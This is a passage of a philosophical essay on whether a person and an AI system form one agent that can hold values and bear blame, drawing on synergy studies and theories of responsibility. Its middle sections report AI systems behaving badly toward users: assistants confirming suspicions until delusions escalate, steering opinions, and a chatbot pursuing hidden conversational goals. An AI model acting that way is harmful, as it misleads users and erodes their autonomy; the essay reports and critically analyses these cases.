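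If the person's and the AI's mistakes about the birds were independent, at least one of them would be right on roughly 95 per cent of the pictures (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). The pairs got 90 per cent, so people must have been quite good at telling when to trust the AI. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88 per cent, but the pairs did worse than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

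Synergy needs this kind of judgement. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes an earlier result that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining the two answers uses only each member's overall accuracy. Someone who knew only the bird scores could do no better than follow the person every time. In the experiment, the people supplied the judgement, and in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final choice. This fits the tool description well, since a birdwatcher also does better if she knows when to check her field guide, and people don't usually regard her and the book as one agent.

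Most of the systems in that review were older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some errors may therefore remain, but the result has now appeared in two almost entirely different sets of studies.

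The newer analysis also found more synergy when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. The grant pair works this way. But studies that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a reason to run controlled experiments.

### Results that neither member explains

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked more closely at what the person contributes. They used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI, and estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, raised it by 23. (Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but the comparison is with people alone, so in the vocabulary of the meta-analyses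 it is augmentation.)

People's ability to work with an AI turned out to be distinct from their ability to work alone. Those with a stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, did better with the AI but not alone. Similarly, in *ChatBench*, a set of 7,336 conversations in which people answered test questions with an AI's help, an AI's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

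We can't tell from the members' solo scores how well a pair will do. The person's skill at working with AI explains part of what those scores miss. An analyst could add that skill to the description of the officer and still treat the pair as a person and a tool, so the limits of solo scores aren't enough to show that the pair is a unit.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same study. They split the information that a person (H) and an AI (A) carry about an outcome (Y) into four parts:

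I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red + Syn

Un(H) is information that only the person provides, Un(A) is information that only the AI provides, Red is information that either could provide, and Syn is information available only from the two together. By their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if Syn is above zero.

Suppose a bus project succeeds if a large bus serves the main road or a small bus serves the lanes, and fails otherwise. The officer knows only the size of the bus, and the AI system has only the route. If all four combinations are equally likely, neither fact alone helps predict whether the project will succeed, because each size succeeds half the time and so does each route. The two facts together determine the outcome, so they provide one bit of information about it, all of which is synergistic.

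Riedl and Rosas argue that the real pairs also had some synergistic information. On problems the AI couldn't solve alone, it should have had almost no information of its own to contribute, yet people still did better with it than without it. If a problem was also very hard for the person alone, there was little redundant information either. They argue that the gain couldn't be the person's own knowledge in another form, because the person hadn't been able to solve the problem alone.

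An AI that gets a problem wrong may still rule out a bad answer or recall a useful formula, so its failure doesn't prove that it had nothing to offer. Riedl and Rosas reply to a related worry, that the AI merely draws out something the person already knew. They count this as synergy too, because the knowledge didn't appear in the person's solo answers. This fits their definition, but it makes synergy weak evidence for a composite agent, since a crossword clue draws out knowledge in the same way. A spreadsheet could also combine the two members' entries in the bus example, as it could in the mobile library example.

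The study is more informative about mutual adjustment, where its result counts against a composite agent. If the person and the AI had been adapting to each other, the benefit of working together should have varied more from problem to problem than a simple model predicted, but it varied less. Riedl and Rosas conclude that only the person was adapting, by learning when to delegate, question or trust, although they note that two-way effects are hard to identify when everyone has the same AI partner. A composite agent doesn't need equal members, but if the AI never responds to the officer's mistakes, only she can keep the pair working toward its goal.

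### Why a good score isn't a shared value

In all these experiments, the researchers set the task and decided what counted as success. A pair that classified 90 per cent of the birds correctly would get the same score whether the person cared about birds, wanted the fee or was competing with a friend.

A composite agent with values of its own might even score badly. Suppose the charity measures its grants by the number of people they help, but the pair consistently prefers projects that reach isolated villages. The pair will probably score lower than the AI system alone, which ranks projects by benefit per pound. An evaluator would report a loss from working together, even though the pair might be pursuing its own standard very effectively. So the negative averages in the meta-analyses aren't evidence against composite agents, just as a company can still be an agent if its best employee would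 make better decisions alone.

To learn about values, researchers need tasks in which people can reasonably want different things, and a record of what the person and the AI each prefer before they start working together. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether a joint choice reflects a new standard, a compromise, or one of the two getting its way.

### When the AI changes what people think

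For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

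Because the researchers chose the assistant's opinion, they knew which way the influence ran. The person moved towards the assistant's view, while the assistant's instructions stayed the same. The post may therefore have matched that view quite closely without a composite agent having written it. The case for a composite agent would be stronger if the person and the assistant had both started with firm views, both shifted, and then kept applying the resulting standard to new topics.

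Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied people's own conversations instead of a set task. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations that clearly weren't relevant, and another rated the rest, so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading users' messages. (Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic.)

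The researchers looked for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over value judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's values. They rated the risk for value judgements "severe" when the user systematically relied on the AI to decide what was right, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. Each kind of severe risk appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

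When people left value judgements to the AI, they nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was treating them badly. The AI often judged someone's character or told the user what to do, and users rarely pushed back. This pattern usually held throughout a conversation. If the pair's values are modelled as a weighted sum of the two members' scores, the AI had most of the weight on the question the user asked, but nothing in the conversation indicated a standard that belonged to both.

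These figures mostly concern what could happen. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually acted against their own values, and in 0.048 per cent they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They found no case in which a value judgement had demonstrably become less the user's own. Their method was unlikely to find one unless the user noticed the change and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose standards have shifted may not regret the change.

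The ratings are also approximate. Over 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a "mild" case that the AI rated "moderate" counts as agreement. And a single conversation can't show whether a person would apply the AI's verdict to the next case. An officer's values might change over a year of screening while each day's conversation looked harmless.

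Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then told it that the words hadn't felt like their own. These users still had a standard for rejecting what they and the AI had produced together. If the officer said the same about a grant, it would suggest that she had delegated the decision and regretted it, and would count against attributing the grant to values she shared with the AI.

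The conversations about false beliefs involved more mutual adjustment. A user voiced a suspicion, the AI confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation and asked again. In most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues identified, these exchanges escalated, and some users ended up with elaborate stories of surveillance or divine missions. These stories may have gone well beyond what the users believed at the start. But the pair was very poor at correcting itself, because it treated everything that happened as further proof. Such a pair is closer to the dysregulated hybrid in *Cognition spaces*, where a person and a machine amplify each other's errors, than to an agent that notices when its beliefs conflict with the evidence.

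Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for anyone using the members' endorsement to decide what a pair values. People may approve of an answer at first and object to it later, so researchers would need to ask them again after some time.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects systematically different values from the work of people without AI, and that these teams might still outcompete people without AI by being faster or more capable. Researchers could test for a difference in values by giving the same grant applications to officers working with and without an AI system. They would also have to let the AI system choose alone to find out whether any difference came from the pair or only from the AI. The study of Claude conversations had no such comparison.

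### Who steers the conversation

Influence over a conversation is easier to observe than a change in values. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a chatbot companion called "Day" and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month. Day followed a hidden strategy. In "vertical" mode it kept asking about one subject in depth, and in "horizontal" mode it acted bored and changed the subject. Towards the end of follow-up interviews, the researchers showed participants the strategy, along with the profile and goals that the system had written for each of them.

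Yun and colleagues describe control as shifting from turn to turn. Half the participants felt at times that Day had its own agenda, and one said she couldn't catch her breath between its questions. Others took control, for example by answering every question with one of their own. Day also influenced what participants did. One began using exclamation marks because Day did, and another went to a bookshop with his girlfriend after Day suggested it. Participants influenced Day too, and it started criticising one of them after he asked it to be more critical.

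The researchers call the result hybrid agency, meaning that the two sides jointly shape intentions and outcomes that neither would have produced alone. This is a weaker claim than saying that the two form one agent. One participant felt uncomfortable and gave short answers, so Day changed the subject, which made her more uncomfortable. The two were adjusting to each other and produced an outcome that neither was aiming at, but they weren't acting together to bring it about or correct it.

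Some of the adjustment was also an illusion. One participant thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but in horizontal mode Day never went deeper with anyone. Day did respond to each person over the longer term, though, because before each session a second AI model read the whole conversation history and wrote new goals for it. Bratman's conditions require intentions to be out in the open, and the participants didn't know about these goals until the interview, so it is hard to say that they and Day shared an intention.

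Interviews can show how much control people thought they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. The participants were few and mostly young, and they knew that researchers might read their messages. After seeing the strategy, about half reinterpreted Day's apparent learning, although many still spoke of what Day "wanted".

The study contained something close to a replacement test. The researchers changed Day's strategy on fixed dates, and 18 of the 22 participants talked to it under both strategies. If a participant and Day had formed a composite agent that valued getting to the bottom of the participant's problems, the pair should have compensated when Day started changing the subject. The participant might have kept bringing the conversation back, and the conversations might have become deep again over several sessions. Yun and colleagues didn't analyse the transcripts for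 this. Finding it wouldn't have been enough to show a composite agent, because a participant who wanted deep conversations for her own reasons would have done the same.

They also call the company behind a chatbot an "invisible third actor", since it can change the system without telling anyone. In this study, the researchers had that role. They chose how persistent Day would be, so when a participant felt that Day was dragging the conversation along, some of the steering came from the researchers.

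### People who call themselves a dyad

A few people go further and describe themselves and a chatbot character as a single unit. The best-known account, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), concerns "spiral personas", a family of AI characters that claim to be conscious and often speak of spirals. From about May 2025, users began introducing such characters on Reddit, often in several forums about AI sentience at once. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which covers the same posts, reports that many were signed with both the person's name and the character's, and that the users called the relationship a "dyad". Posts about the AI almost entirely replaced posts about the users' earlier interests.

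This is evidence about how those people see themselves. Team reasoning, as Gold and Sugden describe it, requires people to identify with a group, and someone who signs everything as half of a dyad may well do so. Their change of interests suggests that the relationship also affected what they cared about. We can't tell from either account how common this is, because both draw on people who chose to post.

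The description doesn't show that a composite agent exists. Married couples also say "we", and most philosophers still count them as two people. It's also unclear whether both parties are speaking, because the AI seems to have written most of the text in many of these posts. If a chatbot writes "we are one" and the user pastes it into a forum, the words may reflect the user's conviction, the chatbot's tendency to continue in the style of the conversation, or both.

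Lopez's term "parasitic" also conflicts with the users' own. A parasite and its host are two organisms with different interests, so the term implies that there is no joint agent whose values we could ask about. One reader of Lopez's post doubted the comparison, suggesting that users who believe the characters are conscious and in danger may be trying to help them out of misguided altruism. Those users would be acting on values they already had, with a false belief about who needs their help. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, examines what the idea of a parasite would predict, and we could fairly ask the same about the idea of a dyad.

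If each dyad were an agent, its aims should depend on both members, so a dyad with a retired nurse should come to want different things from one with a philosophy student. Those aims should also survive a change of AI model if the new model could take over the role. The evidence is thin but not encouraging. Users share "seed" prompts meant to call up such a character, and when Lopez tried a few on a newer model, they produced something similar about half the time. A character that appears for a stranger who pastes in a few lines doesn't depend much on the person who first wrote about it. If different users' dyads also wanted the same things, such as recognition for AI characters and more people to talk to them, those aims would more plausibly belong to the character, or to the community that shares the prompts, than to any one pair.

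## Whether the pair itself can be blamed

Being an agent isn't enough to deserve blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox gives the example of a dog that dirties the carpet. The dog has goals and acts on what it perceives, which is roughly what List and Pettit require of an agent, but most people don't think it has done anything morally wrong. Storrs-Fox explains that dogs can't understand moral matters. The officer and the AI system could likewise form one agent that nobody should blame for anything.

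Suppose a women's refuge asks the charity for money to stay open. Its application leaves out its address, and a covering letter explains that the address is secret to protect the women who live there. The AI system gives low scores to applications with missing details, so it ranks the refuge thirty-first. The officer sees only the top ten, and the refuge closes. If she had read the application and rejected it for lacking an address, people would rightly blame her. But she never saw it, so it is less clear whether she, the pair or anyone else is to blame.

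### What an agent needs to be responsible

List sets three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. It must have the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to that information. It must control which option it chooses.

He thinks some companies meet these conditions. Many have ethics committees and compliance departments, so an outsider can give the company a moral reason to act differently, and the company can defend what it did or change it. Pettit calls such agents "conversable". Blaming only individuals can leave too little blame for the harm done. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no one ever bore legal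 responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this one.

List regards a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He argues that if a company can be responsible, an AI system could be too, at least in principle. In 2021, he saw a big gap between the goal-directed systems of the time and moral agents. Today's language models can discuss moral reasons at length, and the officer's AI system could probably explain why a refuge hides its address. But List's condition also requires the agent to respond to such reasons, and the system ranked the refuge thirty-first even though it had been given the explanation.

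The pair does reasonably well on two of List's conditions, because it had the covering letter and could have put the refuge on the shortlist. Whether it could respond to moral reasons depends on how the charity has organised the work. Suppose the refuge's manager complains. Moral reasons can influence what the pair does if the complaint reaches the officer, and she and the AI system reopen the case and change the scoring rule, but not if complaints go to an inbox that nobody reads.

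By List's standard, the pair could be conversable even if it relied entirely on the officer for its moral judgment, provided that her judgment changes what the pair does. List considers the worry that companies may respond to reasons only because their members do, and answers that what matters is whether the company responds, however it does so.

### Values that came from someone else

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, are more sceptical. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers may one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that even these robots might not be responsible, because responsibility depends partly on how an agent acquired its values and abilities.

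They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines pairs of "psychological twins". Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. The two women now have the same relevant values and abilities, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because Beth got her values through manipulation. Hakli and Mäkelä think being engineered could undermine a robot's autonomy in the same way.

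The comparison isn't exact, because the brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, whereas an AI system had no earlier values for its developers to override. People don't choose their starting values either. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves describe a man who takes his values from a tyrannical father, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects those values to become a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could have such a history, but they grant, for the sake of argument, a robot that can reflect critically on its values. If that robot can also reject its starting values, the main remaining difference is that engineers deliberately chose them, and many parents try to choose their children's values too.

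This argument doesn't directly cover the pair, because nobody engineered the officer. But Hakli and Mäkelä also argue against blaming groups. People create a group to serve their own purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values. The group can act only through its members' intentional actions, which the members still control. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right, even if its attitudes differ from its members'.

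The grant pair fits only the first half of this argument. The charity's board gave it its purpose and procedure, but no person's intentional action kept the refuge off the shortlist. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that robots, unlike human groups, can act without continuous human control, and a pair with an AI member has some of that independence. To show that the pair isn't to blame for leaving out the refuge, they would have to combine the two arguments, saying that the officer didn't control the ranking and that the AI system can't be responsible for it. Any blame would then fall on the people who set up the arrangement, such as the board.

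### Sharing the blame with the machine

The anthropologist Allan Hanson thinks it is a mistake to look for a responsible individual. *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* notes that many social theorists now explain an action by a wider agency that includes both people and things, rather than only by the motives of individuals. Hanson argues that if this wider agency acts, it should also bear the moral responsibility. His view is consequentialist, and he treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. On this view, the combination of officer, AI system and application form that produced the ranking is responsible for what happened to the refuge. One attraction is that it directs attention to the whole arrangement, so the charity is less likely to reprimand the officer and leave the form unchanged.

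Christian Neuhäuser defends a related view, that people and machines can form hybrid agents in which the machine bears some responsibility for its part in what the hybrid does. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. They also consider three arguments for sharing responsibility between people and machines to be invalid.

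According to the argument from gradual properties, autonomy and control come in degrees, so an AI system with a little of each bears a little responsibility. But a toddler also has a little self-control, and it doesn't follow that she is slightly guilty when she breaks a vase. There may be a minimum below which an agent bears no responsibility. Older children do seem partly responsible for what they do, so a defender of the argument could still claim that some AI systems are above that minimum, but would need evidence about what those systems can do.

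According to the argument from responsibility gaps, any responsibility that people don't bear must belong to the machine, or to the person and the machine together. List, who is much more open to the idea that machines can be responsible, also rejects this inference. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

Hanson's view suggests the argument from extended agency. Even if the officer, the AI system and the form together caused the refuge to lose, not every cause can be blamed. Nobody blames a gun for a murder, although the murderer couldn't have fired without it. Hanson can reply that moral responsibility is only one kind of causal responsibility, so he doesn't have to blame every cause. But he then needs to say what distinguishes this kind, and if the answer is a grasp of moral reasons, the pair has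 to pass the same test as before. Counting a device as part of a person doesn't avoid the test either. Telakivi and colleagues, who include Hakli and Mäkelä, still require the extended agent to be able to act for moral reasons.

Hakli and Mäkelä's reply to Neuhäuser is about the AI system's share of the blame. Even if that share is zero, the pair as a whole might still be to blame, just as a person can be to blame for a punch although her fist can't be.

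### Whether one person's conscience is enough

Storrs-Fox thinks a group that includes AI systems can be to blame if its human members provide the moral understanding. He imagines a future Boeing in which AI systems have replaced many engineers, managers and inspectors. The remaining employees could still recognise that the company had cut corners, and the company could respond by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.

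But having such people somewhere in the company isn't enough. Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is to blame for an action only if it was able to apply its moral grasp to that action. A company whose human staff all worked in marketing might have no way to apply their moral grasp to a decision about aircraft doors.

By this standard, the pair isn't to blame for excluding the refuge if the officer had no way to look below the top ten. It could be to blame if the AI system sent her a weekly list of applications that had lost points for missing details and she never opened it, because the condition requires only that she could have stepped in. Other cases are less clear. If she could have opened any of the forty applications, she could probably have found the refuge. With four thousand, the same access would have helped her very little.

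The pair might also be to blame for an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is to blame for drinking before he drove. The pair might have decided in January, under its own rule for revising its procedures, to stop showing the officer low-scoring applications. If she could have foreseen that this would hide deserving applicants, her moral grasp could have influenced the decision. The pair could then be to blame for that decision, and indirectly for what happened to the refuge. If the board imposed the change, the board is to blame instead.

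Storrs-Fox argues that the human members of a mixed group often don't form an agent of their own, so we can't always blame them as a group instead of blaming the mixed group. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, don't form an agent, because they have no goals of their own as left-handers and coordinate only as part of the whole company. They wouldn't become an agent if AI systems replaced all their right-handed colleagues.

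This reply doesn't work for a pair, which has only one human in it. The proposal is then simply to blame the officer, and nobody doubts that she is an agent. If she reads the refuge's application and strikes it out because she dislikes its manager, she is to blame, and saying that the pair is also to blame adds nothing.

Storrs-Fox gives another reason for blaming groups, which applies better to a pair. He discusses the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many people contributed, and each person's share of the blame may be small compared with the harm. A pair can't spread blame so widely, but it can do harm through a fault in how its members work together. Suppose the AI system marks the refuge "address withheld, for review" and leaves it for the officer to review. She has seen such marks before and reasonably believes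 that the system clears them itself. Neither checks, although both had been told to keep their procedure up to date. The officer's mistake is fairly small, but the pair has left vulnerable applicants without a review for a year.

This is probably the best case for blaming the pair. The fault lies in an arrangement that the two maintain together, and the officer could have applied her moral understanding to it by asking one question. But someone who thinks the AI is only the officer's tool will call this ordinary negligence, like that of a driver who never checks what a warning light means. So the pair would have to pass the tests for being one agent before it could be blamed.

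### Feeling that the pair did wrong

Some philosophers think an agent can be blamed only if it can feel something as well as grasp moral reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä report Robert Sparrow's argument that we can hold someone responsible only if it is at least possible to reward or punish them, and it is hard to see how a robot that can't suffer could be punished. When we blame someone, we also often want them to be remorseful, which seems to involve feeling bad about what they did.

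This looks like a problem for companies, which have no feelings apart from those of the people in them. But a company might have something like sentience through its members. On this view, a company feels that it has done wrong when a member feels this in the course of her job, because of that job, and from the company's point of view. A manager's hunger at a meeting doesn't count as the company's, because being hungry isn't part of the job.

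If only one member of a pair is conscious, all such feelings have to come from her. If the officer learns about the refuge and thinks "I should have asked about those marks", the guilt is her own. If she instead thinks, as the person who speaks for the pair, "we shut out the people who most needed us", the pair might count as feeling guilty. In practice she may not be able to separate her own guilt from the pair's.

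The difference would be clearer if the first officer resigned before anyone found out, and her successor discovered the case in the record. The successor would have nothing of her own to feel guilty about, but she could still feel, on behalf of the pair she has joined, that it did wrong, much as a new prime minister can sincerely apologise for what the state did decades ago. If she feels nothing of the kind and only writes the letter the board asks for, the apology is a formality.

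The pair could also lose its ability to feel remorse more easily than a large company, which keeps this ability when any one person leaves. If the charity replaced the officer with another AI system, the pair would lose it, unless AI systems can feel remorse. By this account, the new pair couldn't be to blame for anything, even if it followed the same procedure and made the same grants. This result is uncomfortable because the charity could avoid blame by removing the person most likely to notice a wrong.

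List doesn't think responsibility requires consciousness, though he thinks consciousness may be necessary for mattering morally in one's own right. Most people may not require it for responsibility either. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) report in *The Accountability Horizon* that Noh found people routinely treat AI systems as moral agents while denying that they are conscious, and spread responsibility across networks of people and AI. This is evidence of how people assign blame, but they could be assigning it wrongly.

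### Dividing responsibility into shares

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that, in some groups of people and AI systems, nobody can divide the responsibility in an acceptable way. Their theorem gives each person and each AI system a share of the responsibility for an outcome, and it places four conditions on the shares:

- Attributability: only those who helped cause the outcome have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
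- Non-vacuity: at least one share is large enough to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when at least one person and one AI system influence each other in a loop. The grant pair would form such a loop if the AI system adjusted its ranking to the officer's decisions while she adjusted her decisions to its ranking.

It also depends on how independent the AI system is, which Tibebu and Shemtaga measure by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a product of 0.72. According to the theorem, neither member can foresee an outcome of the loop with a probability above 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. The foreseeability condition limits each member's share of the responsibility to 0.28, so the two shares add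 up to at most 0.56, and at least 0.44 belongs to nobody. In a loop of two, some responsibility belongs to nobody whenever the product is above 0.5. With *n* members in the smallest loop, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*.

The conflict between the conditions comes mostly from the foreseeability condition, which is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so under this condition his share of the responsibility can't be more than a sixth. Nobody else caused the death, so five sixths of the responsibility is left over. The conditions therefore conflict even when there is no AI system and no loop. Most people would say the man is fully responsible because he knowingly took a terrible risk.

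Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that acceptable shares always exist below the threshold. But their proof assumes that the probabilities with which the contributors could foresee the outcome add up to at least 1, and the revolver case shows that they can add up to less.

The limit on foresight is also a problem, because some outcomes are easy to predict even when the AI system contributing to them is not. With forty applicants, one grant and no other information, anyone can foresee with probability 0.975 that a particular applicant will lose. The theorem would limit this to 0.28 for the pair above. The appendix's proof for two agents includes a term for how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the limit in the main theorem leaves it out.

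The theorem may also not cover the cases that matter most to the charity. If the AI system ranks the applications and the officer chooses from the top ten, but those choices never feed back into the system, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider responsibility in such arrangements fully divisible, but the refuge dropped out under this kind of arrangement without anyone deciding to reject it. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups don't help here because, as they say, these check only that the model is consistent, not that it fits real systems.

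Even if the theorem were sound, it wouldn't rule out blaming the pair, because it only concerns dividing responsibility among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. But as List's hurricane example shows, responsibility that no individual bears doesn't automatically belong to something larger. The pair would still have to be the kind of agent that can bear it.

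### Compensation without blame

The law can sometimes compensate people without deciding who deserves moral blame. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose different rules for different situations. If an AI system acts independently on a company's behalf, the company would be liable for it much as an employer is liable for an employee. If the person's actions can't be separated from the machine's, the law would treat the human-machine association as a collective actor and apply a form of enterprise liability.

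This could help the refuge. If it had a legal claim, it wouldn't have to prove whether the officer or the AI system made the mistake, which may be impossible if the two had been adjusting to each other for a year. But a court could treat the pair as a collective actor without finding that it had beliefs, goals or any grasp of moral reasons. The law already treats companies as persons for practical purposes, so a similar status for the pair wouldn't be evidence that it is an agent.

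For AI systems that aren't moral agents, List also suggests making their owners or operators strictly liable, meaning that they pay for the harm even if they did nothing wrong. He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or people who legally represent them, are fit to be held responsible. Storrs-Fox would go further in one respect and often require AI systems to act only as members of groups that include people, so that there is an agent to blame when something goes wrong. Under that requirement, keeping an officer on the payroll wouldn't be enough for the charity, because she would need to see applications like the refuge's while she could still change the result.
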